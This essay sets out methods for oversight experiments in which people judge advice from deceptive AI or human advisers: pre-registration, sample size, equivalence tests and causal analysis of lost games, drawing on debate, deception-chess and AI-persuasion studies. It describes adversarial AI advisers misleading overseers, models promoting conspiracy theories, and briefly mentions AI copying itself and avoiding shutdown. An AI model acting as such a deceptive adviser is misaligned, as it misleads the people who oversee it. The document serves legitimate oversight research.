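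People's trust in AI assistants in general also fell during the study, whether or not they had seen the labels. Smith and colleagues attribute this to talking to a manipulative AI. But they measured trust after the first stage of the debriefing, so learning that the AI had been manipulative may also have contributed. Most participants used AI assistants every week, so an ethics committee should know in advance that taking part may lower their trust in the technology.

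Letting participants stop at any time without losing their pay is fairer to them, and it lets the team observe a defence that real users have. Smith and colleagues required at least seven messages, and they acknowledge that this prevented them from seeing whether people would have walked away. The team should count leaving as a separate outcome, because someone who leaves has escaped the adversary but may still not have the right answer.

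The safest tasks have invented stakes, such as fictional job candidates or simulated funds. An adversary that advises participants about their own savings or health could harm them before the debriefing, and some may leave without being debriefed.

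## Fixing the sample size and the conclusions in advance

In the two chess games of 2023, Alex beat the program but trusted a liar, while Max lost but identified both liars. A team that had not defined success beforehand could have reported both games as successes.

Pre-registration removes this choice. Before collecting data, researchers publish a dated record of their hypotheses, design and planned analysis, usually on a site such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, so readers can later compare the plan with the results. Medical researchers adopted the practice first. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) describes why psychologists followed. In a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

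### How later choices change a result

Researchers can change a result without making up data, by deciding afterwards which sessions were fair. Michael and colleagues reviewed every session that overseers got wrong, 24 debates and 25 sessions with a single human adviser. The question was faulty in three of the debates and one of the single-adviser sessions, and the overseer had misread the question in four debates and one single-adviser session.

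Michael and colleagues kept all the losses with faulty or misread questions in their analysis, though dropping them would sound reasonable. Nobody had looked for such questions among the sessions that overseers got right, so dropping these sessions would have removed only losses. If none of them had both faults, debate's accuracy would have risen from 84% to 88% and the single adviser's from 74% to 76%. The p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good, would have fallen from 0.04 to about 0.01.

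Deciding when to stop an experiment based on its results also distorts them. If a team tests for significance five times, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, it will find a difference in about 14% of experiments where none exists, instead of the intended 5%. Registering a fixed number of sessions prevents this.

A team whose games take hours may prefer to register a stopping rule based on the likelihood ratio. The team states in advance how often overseers should win if the method works and how often they should win if it does not. It stops when the results are 20 times as likely under the first win rate as under the second. If the second rate is the true one, the chance of ever reaching that point is at most 1 in 20, however many games the team plays.

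### What an oversight experiment should register

Any registration should give the hypotheses, the sample size, the main measure and the statistical test. An oversight experiment needs four more entries.

The check on the adversary's strength is one of the things to fix in advance, along with the result that counts as passing, such as a significant fall in accuracy compared with no advice. This check needs its own sample size. Detecting a fall from 75% to 60% with reasonable reliability takes about 150 judgements in each condition. With only 30 in each, the check would miss a fall of that size three times in four.

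The team should also define what counts as a loss. If overseers give probabilities, the definition has to cover someone who ends at exactly 50% and someone who leaves without answering.

The registration should list the criteria for voiding a session. Somebody should be able to apply each criterion without knowing who won, and it must apply to wins as well as losses. For example, a session could be void if the overseer failed a quiz on the rules before receiving advice. Mistakes by the honest adviser should not normally void a session, because a method that depends on an honest adviser also depends on that adviser's skill.

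Finally, the team should write down the conclusion it will draw from each possible result. Suppose it compares overseers with and without the method, against the same adversary, and considers a difference of less than 10 points too small to matter. It could register these conclusions:

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The adversary fails its check | No conclusion about how the method copes with deception |
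| The 95% interval for the gain is entirely above 0 | The method helps against this adversary |
| The interval is entirely below 0 | The method does harm |
| The interval is entirely between −10 and +10 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| Anything else | Inconclusive |

Two of these can be true together. An interval from +2 to +8 would mean that the method helps, but too little to matter.

A team can still adjust a registered experiment after a pilot if it registers the rule for doing so. Vaccaro's example is switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy is above 90%. Teams can also explore their data freely if they label the results as exploratory. *LLM Wardens*, for instance, registered the prediction that warnings would reduce the adversary's success, but treated the harm to honest advisers as an exploratory question.

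### How many judgements are enough

The power of an experiment is the chance that it will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. To compare two success rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the number of judgements needed in each condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

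For the 84% and 74% that Michael and colleagues found with human advisers, this gives 7.85 × (0.134 + 0.192) / 0.01, or about 256 sessions per group. Their study had 154 debates and 96 single-adviser sessions, so it had only about a 46% chance of detecting a true ten-point gain.

It did find a significant gain, but the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. Low power also tends to inflate reported gains. With these numbers, an observed gain must be about 10 points or more to be significant. If the true gain were 10 points and many teams ran this experiment, those with significant results would report nearly 15 points on average.

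The results with GPT-4 as the adviser are even less certain. Overseers were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 single-adviser sessions. The interval for debate's effect runs from about −14.5 to +10.5 points, which includes the ten-point gain seen with human advisers. The two effects differ by 12 points, but the interval for that difference is about −4 to +28, so the data don't show that debate works better with human advisers than with GPT-4.

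Recchia and colleagues set the sample size for their first study in advance, calculating that 192 participants would give them an 85% chance of detecting a small effect. Their main question was whether people with the model would beat the model alone. They had predicted that people would, but found the opposite. The planned sample size makes that result hard to dismiss as an accident of a small study.

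### Repeated judgements by the same people

These calculations treat every judgement as independent. But 19 people took part in the science fiction experiment, most of them many times, and some were much better overseers than others. The two best were right in all 36 debates they judged. A second judgement from the same person therefore adds less information than one from somebody else.

If each overseer makes m judgements and any two judgements by the same person have a correlation of ρ, then n judgements are worth about

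n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. The correlation would be 0 if everyone were equally skilled and 1 if each person were always right or always wrong. With 154 debates spread evenly over 19 people, m is 8.1. If we assume a correlation of 0.1, the 154 debates are worth 154/1.71, or about 90.

The number of independent debates to which the sample is equivalent depends on the assumed correlation. The statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to their data implies a lower correlation for human debates, roughly 0.02 to 0.06, which would make the sample equivalent to about 110 to 135 independent debates. Their main comparison was still just significant after they allowed for differences between overseers, though the p-value rose from 0.04 to 0.0487. The rise was small partly because many of the same people judged both kinds of session, and a strong overseer raises both scores. With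 GPT-4 as a single adviser, however, overseers differed much more in skill, so the interval of −14.5 to +10.5 is probably too narrow.

This table shows how many judgements a team would need in each condition to detect a gain over 74% accuracy. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.1 and different overseers in each condition.

| Gain to detect | Every judgement independent | Eight judgements per overseer |
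|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,125 | 1,912 |
| 10 points | 256 | 436 |
| 15 points | 101 | 172 |
| 20 points | 49 | 83 |

Experiments with AI overseers have the same problem, because a team can easily run one question hundreds of times. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, warns that treating repeated samples as independent makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula that accounts for the number of questions and the number of answers to each.

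*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used a pilot to plan its sample size and counted each run separately. The final study had 468 pairs of runs for each model, far more than planned, but they came from only 36 tasks. The analysis treated the task as the unit, so the planned power no longer applied. The smallest difference in correctness that the study could reliably detect ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

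The number of adversaries can also limit what an experiment shows. If one person plays the liar in every session, recruiting 300 overseers gives a precise estimate of how well people resist that person, but little evidence about how well they resist other liars.

### No losses and no difference

Even if overseers never lost, the result can be weak evidence that a method is safe. If a method loses a fraction p of the time, the chance of no losses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n (the rule of three), so any loss rate up to roughly 3/n remains plausible.

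After 30 independent games without a loss, the true loss rate could still be close to 10%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 games. If three overseers each played ten of the 30 games, and results from the same overseer have a correlation of 0.1, the 30 games provide about as much information as 16 independent ones, and the upper limit on the loss rate rises to around 19%. With one loss in 30 independent games, the limit is about 15% instead of 10%, so a team that finds a reason to void its only loss makes the method look considerably safer.

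A small experiment can easily miss a large effect, so a non-significant difference does not by itself show that there is no effect. Equivalence testing can provide evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin on either side of zero.

With a margin of 10 points, the GPT-4 comparison fails this test because its interval extends beyond both −10 and +10. The 90% interval that researchers often use for equivalence would run from about −12.5 to +8.5, which narrowly excludes a ten-point gain from debate but not a ten-point loss. A team should register both the margin and the confidence level, because either can change the conclusion.

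Showing that two methods are equivalent takes a large sample. If both are 80% accurate, a team needs about 336 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of showing, with a 95% interval, that their accuracies differ by less than 10 percentage points. To show a difference of less than 5 points, it needs about 1,345.

### A registered study of AI persuasion

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) is an example of good registration. In its four online experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with an AI told to argue for or against it. They rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion.

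The researchers registered the first, second and fourth experiments. The third repeated the registered design of the second, except that the AI had to argue truthfully. The researchers decided on that change before collecting any data, but because they had not registered the third experiment separately, they labelled all its results exploratory. These include one of the paper's most encouraging findings, that instructing the AI to be truthful cut its success at promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds.

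They labelled other unplanned analyses as "post hoc" and listed every departure from the registered plans in a supplement. In the fourth experiment, for example, they had registered an analysis that did not adjust for people's initial beliefs, so they marked the adjusted version as a departure. They also reported that Google upgraded one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, during data collection.

For null results, Costello and colleagues gave equivalence bounds, which are much more informative than reporting only that a difference was not significant. In the first experiment, the AI raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The difference was 1.5 points, with an interval from −0.95 to 4.01, so any advantage for either direction was unlikely to be more than about 4 points.

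The fourth experiment shows why a team should decide in advance what to do when the adversary refuses. An automated check found that Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of the conversations where they were told to. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21% and usually argued against the theory instead. Participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Across all conversations, arguing against a theory changed what people would post 28 times as much as arguing for it. Among conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, the ratio was about three.

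Both figures are legitimate, because they answer different questions. The ratio of 28 describes what happens when someone asks these models to mislead, while the ratio of three describes only models that try to, which is the case an oversight experiment is usually about. Costello and colleagues had registered an analysis that kept every conversation, and they reported the ratio of three beside it.

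### Experiments that cost almost nothing to repeat

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments on AI models makes registration more necessary, because a team can try hundreds of versions and report one. Some economists have argued instead that registration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. To show the danger of selective reporting, Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, the AI models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

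Researchers have the same freedom in an oversight experiment with AI models in every role. A small change to the adversary's instructions may make the adversary much less convincing, and a team that wants its method to succeed could stop improving the instructions at that point. Vaccaro would have teams register the exact model versions and instructions, along with how many they tried in the pilot.

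*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. Researchers finish their design on current models, register it, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't have tuned the design to that model.

Thomas and colleagues tested this with 20 models, 11 configurations and two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. When a configuration produced a false effect with one model, the effect disappeared with the next model in 17 of 23 cases on one task and 32 of 44 on the other. The average wait for a new model was about two weeks. Many of the false effects were shifts of only a few points on 100 items, so some were probably due to chance and would have disappeared in any new test. The rule therefore helps guard against chance results as well as tuning.

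An oversight experiment registered for the next model release may end up with a poor adversary. This could have happened with GPT-5.2, which mostly refused to mislead. The team should therefore state in the registration that a model must pass the check on adversary strength, and that they will move on to the following release if it fails.

### Agreeing with sceptics beforehand

A team that writes its own plan can still choose a test that its critics consider irrelevant. In an adversarial collaboration, the critics help write the plan. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe this method in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025) combined the method with registration in two studies with 6,181 people, which tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology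 and resistance to evidence.

In an oversight experiment, sceptics of the method could prepare the adversary while its supporters train the overseers. Each side would then have a reason to do its part well, and sceptics would find it harder to dismiss a win for the overseers by saying that the adversary was weak.

Both sides should also write down how likely they think each result is if the method works and if it does not. Suppose a supporter gives the method a 70% chance of working and a sceptic gives it 20%. If both agree that a win is four times as likely if the method works as if it does not, a win would move them to 90% and 50%, and an equally informative loss would move them to 37% and 6%. But if the sceptic considers the adversary so weak that a win is only 1.19 times as likely if the method works, a win would move the sceptic to just 23%. Both sides should find this out before the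 experiment, while there is still time to strengthen the adversary.

People may still not change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion in 2023 between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. They looked for questions, mostly to be settled by 2030, whose answers would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants did not credit the discussion for their changes. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find AI with dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides.

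The LessWrong commenter who suggested testing players with two honest chess engines doubted that any result would change minds on the larger questions about AI risk. The institute's figures support that doubt, because a chess result would presumably matter even less to the institute's participants than evidence of dangerous abilities in real AI systems. But an experiment can be worth running if it changes minds about a narrower claim, such as whether overseers can resist a particular kind of adversary at a particular skill gap. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* gives some hope of that. It surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, and about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated.

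Joint design also has a drawback. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, warns that looking for tests on which every theory makes a prediction can lead researchers to test peripheral claims. Supporters and sceptics of an oversight method might similarly agree to use a chess puzzle as a test because both can predict the result, even though neither thinks it resembles the problem they disagree about.

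### What registration cannot fix

A team can explore privately, find a version that works and then register it as if it were new. Vaccaro's requirement to disclose pilot tests makes this riskier, because others may find records that contradict the disclosure, but a dishonest team can still lie. Registering the experiment for an unreleased model is better protection where possible. When the participants are human, an independent team could repeat the registered experiment with new overseers.

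Registration also can't turn wins against a weak adversary into strong evidence, and a registered result doesn't automatically apply to other models, tasks or groups of people. A team can register several of each and commit to reporting them all, but it still has to choose which ones to include.

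## Finding out what caused a result

A loss to the deceptive adviser can result from the question, the interface, the time limit, the instructions or the honest adviser, as well as from the oversight method. A win can also have causes other than the method. Registering conclusions in advance limits the excuses a team can make, but the team still has to work out which part of the experiment produced the result.

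### Transcripts, tags and reruns

A team should begin by reading the transcripts to find the decision that lost the game or led to the wrong answer, and what the overseer believed at that moment. Transcripts can also expose faults in the scoring. While running the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky and colleagues noticed from the debates that some tests in BigCodeBench, a set of programming problems, did not match the written tasks. An overseer could have been right about such a problem and still been marked wrong.

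Next, readers tag each session with its likely causes, using a list written beforehand. They should tag wins as well as losses. If the honest adviser overlooked good evidence in 46% of losses but also in 40% of wins, the omission probably explains few of the losses. Elasky and colleagues sampled about 20 transcripts of each outcome on their programming problems: right solutions accepted, right ones rejected, wrong ones accepted and wrong ones rejected. They then used a questionnaire to record, for example, whether the overseer had worked through the problem itself or only cited what the advisers said.

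A tag is a guess about the cause. To test it, the team repeats the experiment with new overseers, removing the suspected cause and changing nothing else. When Elasky and colleagues gave one overseer model simpler instructions, its score with a single adviser rose while its score with debate barely changed. Debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3, so about half of the lead depended on the wording of the instructions.

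Sometimes a loss needs two causes at once. Suppose an overseer believes a certain lie only when hurried. Removing either the time limit or the liar would prevent the loss, so it makes no sense to ask what share of the loss each one caused. The team would need four versions of the experiment: one with both the time limit and the liar, one with only the time limit, one with only the liar, and one with neither.

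### The lost chess game

In the second deception chess game, Max, a newcomer, received advice from one honest adviser and two liars, and lost to a computer program. Several of his decisions have more than one possible cause.

| Move | What Max did | Possible causes | A way to test them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 15 | Played moves the advisers had not suggested | Confusion about notation | Let advisers point to squares on a board |
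| 17 | Followed the liars over the honest adviser | Persuasion, or his belief that only one adviser was lying | Tell the player how many are lying |
| 22 | Captured a rook and lost his queen | Fear of running out of time, or persuasion | Replay the position without a clock |

A chess engine could measure how much each move worsened Max's position. If the moves at 2 and 15 worsened it only slightly, confusion about notation did not directly lose him the game. Zane, the organiser, mainly blamed the lack of time. Max said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who recommended the capture was lying. If he already thought so at move 22, time pressure explains the capture better than persuasion does. A record of his trust in each adviser during the game would have shown what he believed at that point.

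Zane described the notation trouble and the short time limit as confounders, outside influences that make a result hard to interpret. One reader objected that they were part of what the game was supposed to measure. People who rely on AI advice about something they barely understand will also be confused and short of time, and preventing elementary mistakes is part of the advisers' job. It would also be worth knowing if Max was too suspicious to let the honest adviser stop and explain the notation, or if the adviser expected him to be.

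A second reader accepted this argument for time but not for notation. Nearly every legal move in a chess position is bad, so a player who keeps misreading moves would lose even if every adviser were honest. This reader added that nobody would ask someone who had never written code to align an advanced AI. The first reader replied that today's experts may understand the skills needed to align a superhuman AI about as well as a complete beginner understands programming. A beginner writing a difficult program with advisers of varying honesty might therefore be an even better experiment than chess.

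Zane agreed with the second reader about notation, arguing that real overseers will know their goal even if they don't know how to reach it. This is a weak reason to set the notation aside, because Max also knew his goal but had trouble carrying out the advice.

The first reader's suggestion about suspicion also explains only part of what happened. Max still got confused at move 15, even though the honest adviser had explained some notation during the opening, and so had Zane, who was not advising on moves and whom Max had no reason to distrust.

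The readers disagree partly about which claim the game should test, since a loss through confusion counts against a claim about ordinary overseers but not against one about competent ones. They also disagree about a fact, which is whether honest advisers could have cleared up the confusion. Rerunning the game with the same time limit and other newcomers, but only honest advisers, would test that. These invented figures show what each reader might expect:

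| Losses per 100 games | Honest advisers, no lesson | With liars, no lesson | Honest advisers, notation lesson | With liars, notation lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion loses games whoever advises | 90 | 95 | 30 | 60 |
| Honest advisers can clear it up | 35 | 90 | 30 | 60 |

The rows differ much only in the first column, so rerunning the game with honest advisers is far more informative here than playing another game with liars. One win with honest advisers would favour the second row by 6.5 to 1 (0.65/0.10), while three straight losses with them would favour the first row by about 17 to 1.

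If the first row is right, the original game could have shown almost nothing about deception, and players need a lesson beforehand. If the second is right, the liars do much of their damage by keeping the player confused, and a lesson would hide part of that damage by reducing their effect from 55 extra losses to 30.

In the honest-advice games, the team could tell some players that every adviser is honest and others that some may be lying. If only the warned players stay confused, suspicion alone is causing harm.

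### Two null results and a positive one

A year before Michael and colleagues found that debate helped, two experiments on the same kind of reading questions found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three quotations from the story. The overseers were 194 online workers, who could also search the whole story for 90 seconds.

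Some overseers saw the quotations and arguments, some only the quotations, and some neither. In each of the three groups of questions, people were most accurate with quotations alone (72% to 74%), less accurate with arguments added (68% to 72%), and least accurate with only the story (63% to 70%).

Three people judged each of more than 1,400 questions in every condition, so the experiment would very probably have detected even a modest gain of five points from the arguments. But many people may have given the arguments little attention. The median time was 57 seconds with arguments and 54 without, and 21 of the 91 people who answered a later survey said they had chosen to ignore the arguments.

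Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed to help because neither side answered the other. They tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), for which new writers added counter-arguments. The 16 overseers, chosen for their performance in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement. They were right 75% of the time with quotations alone, 73% after reading the arguments and 72% after the counter-arguments, and these differences were not significant. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement. Two people rated a sample of the arguments, which averaged more than 7 out of 10 for quality, and those for right answers scored higher.

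Michael and colleagues then changed many things at once:

| | Single-turn study | Two-turn study | Michael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for up to five minutes | Only what advisers quoted |
| Exchange | One argument each | An argument and a counter-argument each | As many rounds as the overseer wanted, 2.7 on average |
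| Overseer could question advisers | No | No | Yes |
| Overseers | Online workers | Selected freelancers | Mostly experienced debaters |
| Debate compared with | Quotations alone, or only the story | Quotations alone | One adviser, wrong half of the time |
| Result | Arguments did not help | Arguments did not help | 84% with debate, 74% with one adviser |

Michael and colleagues suspect that three of these changes mattered: hiding the story, letting overseers ask questions, and leaving the debate's length open. They argue that debaters who may always face another round have more reason not to lie.

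Later experiments give little support to the idea that length made the difference. Arnesen and colleagues trained separate models for single-turn debates, in which neither side could rebut the other, and their AI overseer judged these as accurately as two-turn debates. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the pairings where debate helped, AI overseers gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether or not they saw the rebuttals. Their preliminary tests also found no significant benefit from letting the overseer ask questions. Human overseers may use extra rounds and questions better than these models did, but nobody has tested the effect of either one separately with people.

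Hiding the story is a more likely explanation, since debate has generally helped less when overseers can see the evidence themselves.

The change of comparison may matter just as much. Both 2022 experiments tested whether arguments helped people who already had both sides' chosen quotations, although finding those quotations is part of an adviser's job. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with a single adviser, who had no opponent to quote the passages that a liar left out. Debate could beat a single adviser by supplying those passages, even if the arguments added nothing to the quotations. The 2022 and 2023 results therefore don't contradict each other. To separate the explanations, a team could repeat the 2023 experiment with some overseers who see both sides' quotations but no arguments.

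The 2022 results are good evidence against the narrow claim that short, ready-made arguments help people who already have well-chosen quotations and can search the text. We can infer little from them about overseers who can't see the evidence, because someone who expected debate to help those overseers could still have predicted both null results. Parrish and colleagues also wrote that their first study was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. By the same reasoning, the 2023 success is weak evidence about cases where overseers can see all the evidence but can't understand it.

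### Which errors should shrink and which should grow

For every session with human advisers that an overseer got wrong, Michael and colleagues tagged the causes of the error. A session could have several tags, so the percentages don't add up to 100. In the last column, the first two entries are their predictions and the rest are inferences from the same reasoning.

| Error | Single adviser (25 losses) | Debate (24 losses) | With more skilled advisers |
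|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer could not extract key evidence from a liar | 52% | Does not apply | Should grow |
| Honest adviser failed to use important evidence | 20% | 46% | Should shrink |
| Adviser did not respond to the other side | Does not apply | 21% | Should shrink |
| Liar exploited the overseer's false intuition | 24% | 29% | Could grow |
| Overseer missed a clear argument from the honest side | 20% | 38% | Unclear |
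| Overseer stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | Should change little |

With a single adviser, the overseer can bring out evidence that a liar is hiding only by asking questions. This gets harder as liars become more skilled and as the amount of possible evidence grows. In a debate, the honest adviser can supply the missing evidence, so a more skilled honest adviser should leave less of it hidden.

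These are percentages of losses. When all sessions are counted, liars withheld the key evidence in about 14% of single-adviser sessions, and honest advisers used evidence badly in about 7% of debates.

The tags alone can't show that debate will improve overall, because the liars would become more skilled too. Some of the wins may have come from the liars' mistakes, which nobody tagged. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it is hard to check, because a reader would have to invent a better lie, then guess whether the overseer would have believed it and whether the honest adviser could have answered it. Rerunning a debate that the liar lost could replace some of this guesswork. A stronger liar would take over from an early round, with a new overseer and the same honest adviser.

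Some of the overseers' errors look easy to fix. In a third of the lost debates, the overseer stopped either after one round or immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both cases. If that corrected the outcome of all eight debates, accuracy would rise from 84% to 90%. But extra turns made little difference to AI overseers in the later studies, so a team should test the rule before counting on that gain.

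### A win that prior knowledge may explain

In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people using a chat assistant scored 75.4% on the exam questions. People alone scored 57.2%, as did the assistant when asked directly. Participants credited methods such as resetting the conversation and cross-examining the assistant.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation that fits what they found: participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the rest. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they were right and 5.6 when they were wrong. In a second set of data from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People who reset the conversation at least once were also less likely to be right.

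A rough calculation shows how much this strategy could achieve. Let k be the share of questions a person knows, and suppose the person guesses among the four options on the others. An unaided score of 57.2% then means

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572,

so k is about 0.43. If the assistant is right with probability m on the questions the person doesn't know, the two together score

k + (1 − k)m.

With m at 0.572, this is 75.6%, almost exactly the observed 75.4%.

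The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that people always recognise what they know, and that the assistant is as accurate on the questions they don't know as on the ones they do. The questions people don't know are probably harder for the assistant too, in which case skilful questioning would account for some of the gain. Long conversations may also have been associated with wrong answers only because hard questions lead to both.

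On the timed reading questions, the same calculation predicts 72.0%, but people with the assistant scored 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions. Participants could ask the assistant for a quotation and check it against the story, so some of them may have been verifying its answers.

Answering the questions you know and deferring to the model on the rest becomes less useful as models improve. Under the same assumptions, this strategy scores k(1 − m) higher than the model alone. When k is 0.43, the gain is 18 points for a model that is right 57% of the time, 4 points at 90% and less than half a point at 99%. If the model correctly answers every question the person knows, the strategy has no advantage. Against an adviser that always lies, it would score 43%, below the 57% that people scored alone.

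The first study by Recchia and colleagues comes close to a rerun with prior knowledge removed. They chose topics that few participants would know about, and people with the model did worse than the model alone. But the model, the participants and the number of answer options also differed, and participants did not learn the right answer after each question, so the lack of prior knowledge may not be the only reason the advantage vanished.

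Researchers could rerun the Bowman and colleagues experiment more cleanly by asking participants for an answer and a confidence rating before each conversation. They could then look only at questions on which participants began with no idea. Participants who just defer to the assistant will score the same as it does on those questions. A higher score would show that participants can tell some of the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.
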